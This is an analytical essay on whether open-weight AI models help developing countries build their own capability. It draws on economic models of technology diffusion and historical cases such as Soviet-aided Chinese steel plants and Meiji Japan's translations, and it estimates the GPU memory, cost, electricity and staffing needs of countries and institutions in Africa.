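Technology transfers can fail to produce learning when the recipient lacks what economists and management researchers call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one psychology experiment they cited as evidence, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood the concepts behind it.

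Firms often acquire absorptive capacity as a by-product of their own research or production. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can therefore shut itself out permanently, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". It no longer notices signs that the field has become valuable, and if it does notice, catching up costs more than it would have earlier. Cohen and Levinthal note the irony that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to see why it should want more. Similarly, a health ministry may not realise that it needs staff who can read a benchmark sceptically if it has none already.

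Hiring outsiders solves only part of the problem. Cohen and Levinthal argue that much of the knowledge a firm needs concerns its own routines and problems, which people learn by working there. A foreign contractor can fine-tune a model on nurses' questions, but only the ministry's staff know which drugs the clinics stock.

Cohen and Levinthal's account also gives some reason to doubt that people will learn what they need by working with open weights. Practice makes a firm better at what it already does but adds little of the varied knowledge that people need for something new. They also cite the psychologist Harry Harlow, who worked mainly with monkeys and suggested that little carries over to the next problems if learners stop practicing one type before they have mastered it. If the same is true of engineers, a two-week fine-tuning workshop will teach them little that they can use on other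 problems. These predictions come from research outside AI, and no study seems to have tested them on AI teams.

### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966) had earlier expressed a similar idea in a few lines of mathematics in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They started from the observation that American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations sooner because they could better judge which ones would be profitable. A farmer who understood little of the technical journals was wise to wait and see how an innovation worked for the neighbours.

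Let T be the best technology known anywhere, and A the technology that a country actually uses. The country closes the gap at a speed that depends on its people's skill, h:

dA/dt = φ(h)(T − A)

The catch-up rate φ is higher where people are more skilled. If φ is 0.2 a year, A rises at a yearly rate equal to a fifth of the gap between A and T.

Now suppose that T, the frontier, grows at a constant rate g. In the long run A grows at the same rate. If the country falls further behind, it has more to copy and speeds up, and if it gets closer, it has less to copy and slows down. Once A is growing at rate g, dA/dt equals gA, so gA = φ(T − A), and therefore

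A/T = φ/(φ + g)

The table shows the gap for two illustrative catch-up rates and two illustrative frontier speeds. The last column gives the gap as a delay, which is how long ago the frontier was at the country's current level.

| Catch-up rate φ | Frontier growth g | Long-run share of the frontier, A/T | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 67% | 4.1 years |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 40% | 3.1 years |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 1.5 years |
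| 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% | 1.4 years |

When the frontier advances faster, a country reaches a smaller share of it. A country with a catch-up rate φ of 0.2 drops from 67% to 40% of the frontier when the frontier's growth rate g triples, and it would have to triple φ to get back to 67%. Yet its delay behind the frontier shortens from about four years to three. The time lag can therefore shrink while the gap in ability grows, so the lags that Epoch AI and others publish for open models don't show by themselves whether users of those models are catching up.

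Nelson and Phelps define T, the frontier technology in their model, as the stock of knowledge available to anyone who wants to innovate, unrestricted by patents or trade secrets. Countries lag only because people take time to understand and apply what is available. So even if every AI developer published everything, the model would still predict a gap between the technology available and the technology in use.

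If a single open-weight release lifts the country at 40% of the frontier to 90% overnight, the gain fades. With the country's skills unchanged and no further releases, it will be at about 70% after one year, 58% after two and 44% after five. It drifts back towards 40% because the long-run share depends only on φ and g. The release has a lasting effect only if it raises φ, for instance because the engineers who adapted this model can adapt the next one faster.

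In practice, new releases come every few months, and they could keep the country near 90% without any change in φ. The ministry could easily mistake this for catching up. If the releases stopped, the country would slide back towards the 40% that its own skills support, which is one way to picture dependence.

People who favour open weights can reply that φ depends on more than skill. Licence fees and restrictions also slow the spread of technology, so a lasting practice of open release could raise φ even if nobody learned anything. That is a fair point, but the gain would last only as long as open release continued.

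Nelson and Phelps also found that education helps a country more when technology moves faster. Raising φ by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.22, lifts the country's long-run technology by about 3% when g is 0.1 and by almost 6% when g is 0.3. In this model, the fast pace of AI is a reason to train more people, even if some of what they learn is soon out of date. This holds only if the training helps them deal with new technology and doesn't just teach them to operate the current version.

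### Is there a minimum?

In the Nelson–Phelps model, the countries furthest behind grow fastest because they have the most to copy. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this with a version in which technology far ahead of a country's own is difficult to adopt. Leaving aside anything the country invents itself, the equation becomes dA/dt = φA(1 − A/T), and the country's long-run share of the frontier is 1 − g/φ. If φ is 0.2 and the frontier grows at g = 0.1, the country settles at half the frontier. If g is 0.3, its share shrinks towards zero.

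Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. Their measure of technology was total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. The harsher version fitted the data better. They estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling to keep pace with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated the threshold from the same data, so this is weaker evidence than a test on new data would be, and they do not count it as a formal test.

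By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years. But in this version a country keeps up only if φ exceeds g, so a skill level that was enough for the technology of 1995 may be too low for one that advances as fast as AI.

Foreign direct investment, where a company builds or buys a business abroad, is another way to look for a minimum, since the investor usually brings technology along with the money. The 1998 version of *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth?*, by Borensztein, De Gregorio and Lee, covers investment from industrial countries in 69 developing ones from 1970 to 1989. They found that foreign investment added more to growth than domestic investment did, but only in countries with enough human capital, measured by schooling.

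*FDI, Education, and Economic Growth* (Wang and Wong, 2011) re-ran the analysis on the same data and put the minimum at 0.88 years of secondary schooling for the average man over 25, a level only 29 countries reached. For a country at the sample average of 0.9 years, extra foreign investment worth 1% of GDP raised annual growth by only 0.07 percentage points.

Wang and Wong then adjusted the years of schooling for quality. Zimbabwe's 0.64 years, for example, became 0.3 years of American-standard schooling because its classes were about twice as large. The adjustment lowered the threshold to 0.58 years, and they concluded that countries with better schools need fewer years of schooling. Only 21 countries passed the new threshold, however. The lower number does not mean the test was easier, because the adjustment also reduced the years credited to countries with lower-quality schooling.

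The threshold also seems to hold only for an earlier period. Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza (2022), in *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, found the same pattern for 1970 to 1989 but not after 1990. In the later decades, foreign investment was associated with faster growth in the average developing country, and more schooling, if anything, weakened the link.

Bénétrix and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that global supply chains may be the reason. Once companies could coordinate production across borders, they could place one simple stage in a country with few skilled workers and keep the difficult stages at home. Poorer countries then needed less skill to attract a factory, but they may also have learned less from having one. If this explanation is right, it is an uncomfortable precedent for open weights, because a finished model also lets a country start with few skills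 of its own while pretraining, the difficult stage, stays with the developer.

### Steel plants with and without teachers

Comparisons between countries cannot separate the effect of schooling from other differences between rich and poor countries. A study of Chinese steel plants comes much closer to isolating the effect of training. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build huge industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects, at a cost equal to about 45% of China's GDP in 1949. Each plant was meant to be a copy of a Soviet one, with modern Soviet machinery and then Soviet experts, who were to stay for three years on average. The experts taught engineers mathematics, physics, chemistry and production methods, taught supervisors planning and quality control, and showed technicians how to run the machines.

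Deliveries ran late, and in July 1960, as relations with China broke down, the Soviet Union suddenly recalled its experts and stopped sending equipment. For *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, Giorcelli and Li (2026) collected annual reports on all 304 steel plants in the programme. By the time of the split, 98 plants had received both machinery and training, 91 had received only machinery, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

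The comparison is convincing because accidents largely determined which plants received equipment and training. Plants in Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast furnace in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The experts sent to train workers were delayed because their translators took so long to learn Chinese. They trained workers in Baotou but had to go home before reaching Tangshan. A foreign specialist who toured the plants in the early 1960s saw systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same furnace, workers were "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", and much of the output was scrap.

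Plants that received only machinery did better than those without Soviet help, but their lead began to shrink after about six years and was no longer statistically significant after 20. Plants that also had the training were ahead of the machinery-only plants by about 20% within 20 years, in both output and productivity, and by about 50% after 40 years.

The trained plants kept improving after their teachers had left. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with other countries, only the trained plants made more high-quality steel, developed new processes and eventually replaced the Soviet machines with modern ones. When China opened to trade after 1978, they depended much less on Western machinery than the machinery-only plants and exported more high-quality steel. Their suppliers and customers also became more productive. Plants that had received only machinery did no better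 on any of these measures of upgrading than plants that had received nothing.

The timing of the Soviet withdrawal makes it an almost ideal case for the debate about open weights. The Soviet Union left suddenly and took its technical papers, and the Western embargo meant that China could not easily turn to other suppliers. The plants with trained staff had depended on Soviet help as much as any others, but they coped best without it. Heavy use of foreign technology therefore did not stop a plant from becoming independent, as long as its staff had learned enough before the supplier left.

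This evidence calls for caution, partly because managers in a planned economy had a motive to exaggerate their output. Giorcelli and Li point out, however, that customers could check deliveries, and separate records of new technology show the same pattern. The embargo probably also made the lack of training more harmful than it would be today. A ministry whose Chinese supplier leaves can now look for help in Paris or Bangalore, but Tangshan had no one else to ask.

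The steel results bear on how governments plan their AI budgets. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) propose that spending x on an input such as computing power gives a country a capacity of 1 − e^(−ax), on a scale from 0 to 1, where a is the country's absorptive capacity. With one unit of spending, a country where a = 2 reaches 86% of full capacity, and one where a = 0.5 reaches 39%. The formula shows why the same data centre adds more capacity in one country than in another. But Singh and Sengupta treat a as fixed, whereas the steel plants suggest that training can change it and that buying machines alone does not.

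### Books that people could read

People can learn some knowledge without a teacher if it is written down in a language they understand. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for technical books. In 1870, 84% of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic.

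Japan started in much the same position and then caught up within a couple of decades. Translators at first struggled because Japanese had no words for much of the new technology. The government paid for technical dictionaries that supplied them, and then for large-scale translation. About three quarters of the translators worked for the state. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese.

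Japanese industry took off at almost the same time. In 1883, fifteen years after the Meiji Restoration brought a reforming government to power, 80% of the country's exports were still raw materials and other primary products. By 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled, to around 60%.

Meiji Japan was also building railways, founding banks and employing foreign engineers, so timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared growth across industries. They estimated how much each industry stood to gain from British inventions by comparing the wording of its technical manuals with British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textiles scored high and charcoal scored low. Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had annual export growth that was 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth that was 1.2 points higher.

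This pattern appeared in Japan only after the books did. Before 1890, Japan looked like the rest of Asia, where trade was shifting away from the industries that relied most on British technology. On average, other poor regions, which had no such books, did not develop the pattern. Juhász and colleagues conclude that technical knowledge in a language people could read was probably necessary for industrial growth, but they do not think it was sufficient.

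A recent case from medicine shows how much people with relevant training can learn from published knowledge. In 2021 the World Health Organization set up a centre in South Africa to spread mRNA vaccine technology. Moderna declined to share its methods, so scientists at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, worked from the published genetic sequence of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, with advice from researchers elsewhere. By early 2022 they had made their own version in the laboratory without Moderna's help, though they were still a long way from making millions of safe doses. They had the training to follow the literature and people to ask when it left something out.

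### What carries over to model weights

People can use a model without understanding how it works, which is the most obvious difference between model weights and a blast furnace. A nurse can get useful answers from a newly installed model on the first day. Cohen and Levinthal allow for cases like this, where absorbing outside knowledge takes no special expertise and a firm's own research therefore adds nothing to its ability to do so. Simply using an open-weight model comes close to this, so the old studies probably overstate how much skill a country needs to get some benefit.

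Earlier technology transfers are a better guide to evaluating and safeguarding models. The managers at Tangshan could see the scrap piling up. When a model gives the wrong dose in fluent Khmer, the error is less visible, and the ministry will find out only if someone knows how to test the model. Cohen and Levinthal also expect outside knowledge to require more expertise when its makers did not have the user's needs in mind, as is usual for speakers of languages that the big developers have neglected.

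Open-weight models are also easier to copy than industrial equipment. Soviet factories could not make furnaces fast enough, and a single fire left Taiyuan permanently without one, whereas anyone with enough bandwidth can download Qwen. The main shortages are therefore of computing power and people who can teach. A programme that supplies models without either is only providing what people can already download for free.

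An open-weight release also contains a different kind of knowledge from the books that Japan translated. An American manual of 1851 explained how to lay out a cotton mill, set up its gearing and maintain each machine. Open weights are more like a working machine with most of its manual missing. In this respect, a country that downloads Qwen is closer to Tangshan than to Meiji Japan. A fully open model such as Olmo is closer to the manual, so it would probably be the better choice for a university course, even where a stronger open-weight model is the better choice for the clinic.

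The comparison is harder to make because a steel plant could run the same furnace for decades, while a leading open-weight model is out of date within months. An expert who stayed for three years would see many generations of models, and training on the quirks of one would be worth little by the end. The Soviet experts taught engineers basic science as well as how to run the equipment, which may be part of the reason those plants could later replace that equipment. For an AI team, the equivalent would be learning statistics, experimental design and how to build a good test.

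The biggest difference may be that AI can now do some of the teaching. An engineer in Kampala whose training run fails can ask a model what went wrong and have it correct the code. Models can also translate documentation, which the Meiji government had to pay people to do, although they do it worst in the languages with the least text. In the Nelson–Phelps model, this help would raise φ even if people's own skills stayed the same. A small team could then adapt models that would once have needed a much larger one, and the minimum that earlier studies looked for would fall.

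Whether the team would also learn more is uncertain. Cohen and Levinthal cite research showing that people remember material better the more effort they put into processing it. An assistant that explains each mistake could speed up learning, while one that fixes every mistake without explanation could prevent it. There seems to be no long-term study of which effect assistants have on engineers in recipient countries. Counting the models these engineers release would not show how much they had learned, because both kinds of assistant would increase the number.

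Giorcelli and Li could measure what the steelworkers had learned because their teachers left. A small trial could do the same with AI assistants. Teams would adapt models with an assistant's help for a year, then do a new project either without it or with one that makes deliberate errors, to see whether anyone notices them. The trial would also show how much a country risks by relying on an assistant that it reaches through a foreign API. A team whose assistant is an open-weight model could at least keep using it if foreign access were cut off.

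## The computing power and people that adaptation needs

Engineers who want to learn by adapting open-weight models need chips, and how many they need depends heavily on the task. A single fine-tuning run on a small model costs about a dollar, while running one of the largest models for a year costs millions. Both tasks also need skilled people, who can often earn more in another job or country.

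### How much memory a model takes

AI models normally run on graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and a model runs well only if all its weights fit in the chips' memory. The memory needed is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB. Engineers can round the weights to 4 bits, which loses some quality but cuts the memory to 4 GB, small enough for a good laptop.

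Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1,400 GB even at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 18 of them to serve even one user. Many of the largest open models use only a small share of their weights for each word, which makes them faster, but they still need enough memory to hold every weight.

Each conversation also takes memory. An 8-billion-weight model of the Llama 3 design stores about 0.13 MB for every token. An H100 that holds the model at 16 bits has about 64 GB left over, enough for nearly 500 simultaneous conversations of 1,000 tokens each. That might be enough for a health ministry with a few thousand nurses, since they don't all use the model at once. This need for extra memory is one reason Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3 rather than 18.

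Training a model takes more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, typically needs 16 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the weight itself, two hold the gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, and twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 128 GB. Adapter training freezes those weights and needs 16 bytes only for each number it adds. With 40 million added numbers, the frozen model takes 16 GB and the adapter less than 1 GB, so both fit on one chip with plenty of working space.

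| Task | Bytes per weight | Memory | 80 GB chips, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 0.5 | 4 GB | 1 |
| Run it at 16 bits | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Train an adapter for it | 2, plus 16 per added number | about 17 GB | 1 |
| Fully fine-tune it | 16 | 128 GB | 2 |
| Run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| Fully fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro | 16 | 44,800 GB | 560 |

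### What the work costs

Most organisations outside the big AI companies rent their chips by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compared prices across dozens of providers in November 2026. The median was $3.92 an hour for an H100, $1.94 for the older A100 and $7.99 for the newer B200.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. Suppose the health ministry has 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from nurses, each 500 tokens long, and its team trains on them three times, for a total of 7.5 million tokens. A model with 8 billion weights would then need 6 × 8 billion × 7.5 million, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷, operations. A competent team can get about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second out of an H100, so the run takes 15 minutes and costs about a dollar.

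The same method gives rough prices for larger jobs.

| Task | H100 hours | Cost at $3.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-weight model on the nurses' questions | 0.25 | $1 |
| Continue its pretraining on 10 billion tokens | 333 | $1,300 |
| Train a model of that size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 | $2 million |
| Run the small model for a year on two chips, one of them a spare | 17,520 | $69,000 |
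| Run Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year on 64 chips | 560,640 | $2.2 million |

Real bills would be higher, because these prices exclude staff, data, storage and failed runs. A team new to the work might also get half the speed. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists on-demand rates from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour, depending on the provider. A ministry whose purchasing rules tie it to a large cloud company could pay three times the median.

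A university department almost anywhere could pay for fine-tuning, and most could pay for continued pretraining out of a modest research grant. Ten billion tokens is more text than many neglected languages have online, so projects in those languages will usually run out of text before they run out of money for chips. Evaluation takes even less computing. A model can answer 1,000 test questions in minutes, but two clinicians who each spend three minutes marking every answer will need 100 hours in total.

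Running a service costs more than adapting the model behind it, because the chips have to stay on all year. A medium-sized firm or a ministry could probably afford $69,000 a year for a small model. A rich country's ministry could also afford Kimi, but in a low-income country $2.2 million would be a lot to spend on one model. Adapting Kimi for a short time is more realistic, since a day of adapter training on 32 H100s costs about $3,000, though few teams would know how to do it. A ministry could also rent Kimi for a week to write practice questions and answers, and then train a small model on them.

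Some firms and governments could train a small general model from scratch, but for $2 million they would probably get a worse model than they could download for free. The main reasons to do it would therefore be practice and control over the training data.

Whether to buy or rent depends mostly on how many hours a day the chips will run. IntuitionLabs puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while renting one around the clock costs about $34,000 a year. A service that runs a chip constantly could recover the purchase price in about a year, before counting electricity and staff. A research group that uses a chip two hours a day would pay less than $3,000 a year in rent, so it might need a decade to recover the cost of buying.

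Governments usually want more than a single service. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper from the University of Surrey in Britain, gives approximate costs for four kinds of national capability that it describes as attainable for countries without a leading AI developer.

| Capability | What the state gets | Approximate cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Machines under national control that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier withdraws a model |
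| Data and governance | Control of training and operating data, and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and institutions | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| National models | Open-weight models fine-tuned for national languages and priority fields | Single-digit millions of dollars per model | The market neglects local needs |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent testing, and a supply of people to run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The country cannot judge or absorb AI |

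The paper compiled these order-of-magnitude estimates from other sources, so a finance ministry shouldn't budget from them, but the proportions are still informative. A national model costs millions, while the chip time for adapting a small one costs thousands at most. Data, staff and failed attempts presumably account for much of the difference. By the paper's estimates, a year of evaluation and talent also costs more than building a national model.

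Reda Sadki of the Geneva Learning Foundation, which trains health workers, advises health ministries to put their money into people too. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) argues that developing countries can still control their models but mostly cannot control their hardware. That is right about data centres, but a ministry that wants to answer nurses' questions with a small model needs only a server or two.

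### Are the best open models moving out of reach?

The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, had 70 billion weights and ran on two 80 GB chips at 16 bits per weight. Kimi K3.1 Pro has forty times as many weights and needs at least 18 such chips, even with each weight rounded to 4 bits. Most university groups could run the best open-weight model of 2023 on their own machines, but very few could run today's best.

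Chips are also getting more expensive to rent. Sarı's median hourly rent for chips released since 2024 rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of that rise may come from newer chips entering the group. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring of 2026 that H100 rents had risen 40%. It attributed the shortage partly to demand for open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, so the popularity of open weights is making them more expensive to run. Even people who can pay can't always get a chip, since Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 15% of B200 listings.

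Models of a given quality, however, are getting much cheaper to train and use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of getting answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed falls more than twentyfold in three years, which easily outweighs the rise in rents.

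So the best open models are moving out of reach of universities and poorer governments, even as models good enough for many jobs become easier for them to use. How much a country loses by using smaller models depends on the job. A small model may be good enough for sorting patients' letters, but it is less likely to be enough for defending a power grid against attackers who have the best models, or for working in a language that was rare in its training data. A ministry can only find out by testing, which is another reason to fund evaluation before buying chips.

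### Who can get hold of chips

Computing power is very unevenly distributed. By mid-2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that rent out space, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of its 2025 report on digital progress. According to a count cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them have AI chips in those regions. But the World Bank notes that computing power is easy to trade across borders. A team in Malawi can fine-tune a model on a chip in Finland as long as it can pay and is allowed to send the data.

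The best-known figures on who has access come from *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), which looked at how 11,000 members of Zindi, a data-science competition platform, used computing power. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, a group that promotes AI in Africa. Only 1% of the members had graphics processors on site, and another 4% could pay for them in the cloud. The remaining 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, which gives people limited free use of Google's chips. Hermansen and Gerosa repeat the 1% figure, which leaves out everyone who uses chips over the internet.

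Tsado and Lee add that most of the paying group could afford about $1,000 a month, which they equate with two hours a day on an A100. That works out to about $17 an hour. In another example, $5,000 a month buys five hours a day, or $33 an hour. These rates look more like prices for a machine with eight chips than for a single A100. At the November 2026 median price, $1,000 a month rents an A100 for about 17 hours a day. Chege's Brookings essay repeats the two-hour figure, which now overstates the shortage for people who can pay.

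The correction also affects how donors should spend their money. Tsado and Lee estimate that $1 million in cloud credits would support 10 start-ups for two years at five hours a day, or about 37,000 hours in total. They estimate that the same sum spent on chips in Africa would support 15 start-ups for at least five years at ten hours a day, or about 270,000 hours. But at $1.94 an hour, $1 million now rents more than 500,000 hours. Tsado and Lee also mention that local staff learn to install and manage chips that are owned, which is a better argument for buying than the price.

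People who depend on the free service are much worse off. *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a couple of hours a week on old chips such as Nvidia's T4. A T4 is perhaps a twentieth as fast as an H100, so the 15-minute fine-tuning run would take about five hours. A student with two hours a week would wait more than two weeks to see the effect of each change, and so would learn slowly.

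That student could rent an H100 and have the result in 15 minutes for a dollar, but may have no way to pay. Cloud companies generally want an international bank card. Manouan and colleagues cite a 2021 figure of 4.2% for credit-card ownership in sub-Saharan Africa, where many people use mobile money, which most cloud companies barely support. Prices are in US dollars, so the bill rises when the naira or the cedi falls. In Kenya, the start-ups Qhala and Amini have worked at night, when foreign chips are cheaper to rent, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. A funder could remove much of this obstacle by giving students small prepaid accounts, which would cost far less than a data centre.

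*Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 institutions in 28 countries about their computing in March and April 2026 and kept the 67 most complete answers. The average score was 40% on a scale that also covered software, electricity and finance, and AI chips were among the weakest areas. The institutions scored themselves, and the team recruited them through its mailing lists and LinkedIn, so places with no computing at all probably had less reason to reply.

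Some African countries have public supercomputers. Manouan and colleagues cite a count of up to 35 supercomputers in 11 countries, most built for work such as weather forecasting. Senegal's has 48 V100 chips, a model from 2017. The researchers rate it at 0.54 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second), compared with 72 to 144 petaFLOPS for a single new Nvidia machine with eight B200 chips.

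The comparison exaggerates the gap because it uses high-precision arithmetic for the old machine and low-precision arithmetic for the new one. At the 16-bit precision common in fine-tuning, Senegal's machine should reach about 6 petaFLOPS and the new one about 18. The older chips also cannot use some newer methods that save time and memory. Still, a machine like Senegal's could train adapters for many small models at once if researchers could get time on it and someone kept its software up to date.

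### Electricity and shared machines

Countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to Chege. A blackout does limited harm to fine-tuning, because the team can save its progress and restart. It is a serious problem for a service that nurses rely on, so the ministry needs batteries or a host in a place with steadier power. One H100 draws about 700 watts, which a clinic's solar panels could supply, but 64 of them with cooling need a proper machine room. Baker McKenzie's *The Megawatt and the Token* (2026) cites a forecast that all of Africa will have about 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2030, roughly as much as one large American AI campus.

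Sharing chips makes sense when each user needs one for only a few hours. An incubator in Tunisia shared one Nvidia system among eight start-ups, according to the World Economic Forum. The UN Development Programme's *Africa's AI Moment* describes small shared clusters, run partly on renewable power, that the agency is setting up for start-ups and universities. Korir and colleagues propose small machines for practice at each institution, national machines for fine-tuning and evaluation, and a few regional centres for heavy work. In their survey, 83% of respondents were willing to join a shared system.

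The largest plan is a commercial one by Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, which intends to install up to 12,000 Nvidia chips in several countries for about $720 million. Manouan and colleagues also report an estimate from the Africa Green Compute Coalition, a UN-led scheme, that African developers need 7 million chip-hours to train models. Cassava's chips could supply up to 105 million hours a year, so about 7% of their time would meet that need even if the estimate covers a single year.

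That doesn't prove the plan is too big, because the estimate excludes inference and people who have never had chips may not know how much they would use. But Korir and colleagues warn funders not to assume that demand will appear once the equipment is in place. They recommend that every site show who will run the machines and help users before the machines are installed, and that funders judge a scheme by how many people come back to use it.

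### Who can do the work

There seems to be no count of the people in any recipient country who can fine-tune, evaluate or serve a model, and no breakdown of where they trained. The available figures measure something broader. Zindi had more than 90,000 members in 185 countries in 2025, according to Africa Business' *New Zindi Report Launched at UNGA* (2025), but people can join without any of these skills. Manouan and colleagues reproduce an index of AI talent that scores North Africa at 38 out of 100, Southern Africa at 35, East Africa at 33, West Africa at 28 and Central Africa at 19. The index uses measures such as school completion and the number of software developers per million people, so a country could score well and still have nobody who can tell whether a model gives safe advice in its main language.

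The evidence on particular skills is mostly qualitative. Korir and colleagues found that many institutions lack people who have managed clusters of AI chips or the software that runs on them. This fits Mozilla's finding that developers have more trouble running models than fine-tuning them. According to ITWeb, South African companies have recruited data scientists from abroad because they could not find enough at home. South Africa has some of the best infrastructure on the continent but is still short of data scientists, and it may be drawing them from neighbours that have fewer.

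People cost more than chips in most of these projects. In an older interview in Quartz's *Africa needs more data scientists*, Zindi put a new data scientist's salary at around $30,000 a year and an experienced one's at $50,000 to $150,000. A beginner costs about as much as renting one H100 for a year. Three experienced people would cost the health ministry at least twice as much as the two chips that run its service. Coding assistants may let a smaller team do the same work, but someone still has to notice when the result is wrong.

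Grassroots networks have trained people without waiting for governments. The Deep Learning Indaba has run a machine-learning summer school in Africa since 2017 and supports smaller events in dozens of countries. Besides working on translation, Masakhane's members labelled the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in 10 African languages, and later in 20. Other researchers now use these datasets to train and test models. The labelling suited a network of volunteers because it required knowledge of the languages but very little computing power.

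These networks find it harder to get chips. GalsenAI, a community in Senegal, built an open model that reads Wolof text aloud, using computing power provided by a start-up called Caytu. Manouan and colleagues say that African developers often depend on such gifts. A gift can supply enough computing power to build one model, but the community needs another gift to improve it. Nobody appears to have tracked how many members of these networks now adapt models for a living, or where.

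### Do specialists stay?

Open weights could encourage skilled people to stay in their home countries or make it easier for them to leave. A researcher in Accra no longer has to join a foreign laboratory to study the internals of a strong model, and a local start-up can offer interesting work without training its own model. But engineers everywhere use the same few families of models and the same tools, so someone who learns to fine-tune Qwen in Accra can do the same work in London for more money. Employers abroad have less use for knowledge of how Ghanaian clinics work, so projects built around local data and testing may retain staff better than projects that only teach the tools.

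The data don't show which effect is stronger. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. Some of those who didn't move there may have stayed at home, but others may have gone to Europe, the Gulf or China. Open-weight models spread widely during those years, but many other things changed too, including American immigration policy. The figure also doesn't separate poor countries from rich ones.

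Money and working conditions probably affect whether specialists stay more than the kind of model does. CSIS's *An Open Door* links the loss of engineers from Argentina to economic instability and deep cuts in public funding for education and science. Korir and colleagues report that African universities struggle to keep specialists because companies pay more. A specialist who leaves a university for a bank in the same city is still part of the country's capacity, though the students lose a teacher. This is less clear for someone in Nairobi who works remotely for a California firm. That person may help at a local workshop but is unlikely to be available when the health ministry's system fails.

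A local AI company can succeed and still end up under foreign ownership. InstaDeep, a Tunisian AI company, bought one of Nvidia's AI systems in 2018, and the World Economic Forum credits the purchase with helping it grow to a valuation of $680 million. The German company BioNTech later acquired it. Tunisia may have gained experienced engineers and investors, but a foreign owner now decides what the company works on.

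Researchers could learn more with little effort, because scientific papers list where their authors work. They could follow everyone who published on African or Southeast Asian languages from 2019 onwards and record who moved, who returned and who kept working with colleagues at home. Comparing people who had worked with open weights with people who had used only APIs would give a first indication of whether the weights made a difference. This method would miss engineers who never publish, and they are probably the people a ministry most needs.

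Until such figures exist, a government should plan for some of its specialists to leave. Korir and colleagues recommend permanent posts, career ladders and teams that several small countries share. The health ministry could also train two people for every essential job and have them write down how the system works. If only one engineer can restart the nurses' service, the ministry could lose the service when that engineer takes another job, long before any foreign supplier withdraws a model.

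## What countries outside the US and China have built on open weights

Governments in 67 countries outside the United States and China have backed at least one sovereign AI project, an effort to build national computing power, models or data. Some of the developers adapt open-weight models, some train their own from scratch, and several do both. A few teams that began with someone else's weights now train their own models, as would be expected if adapting a model teaches people harder skills. But some teams that never adapted a model also train their own.

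### Counting national projects

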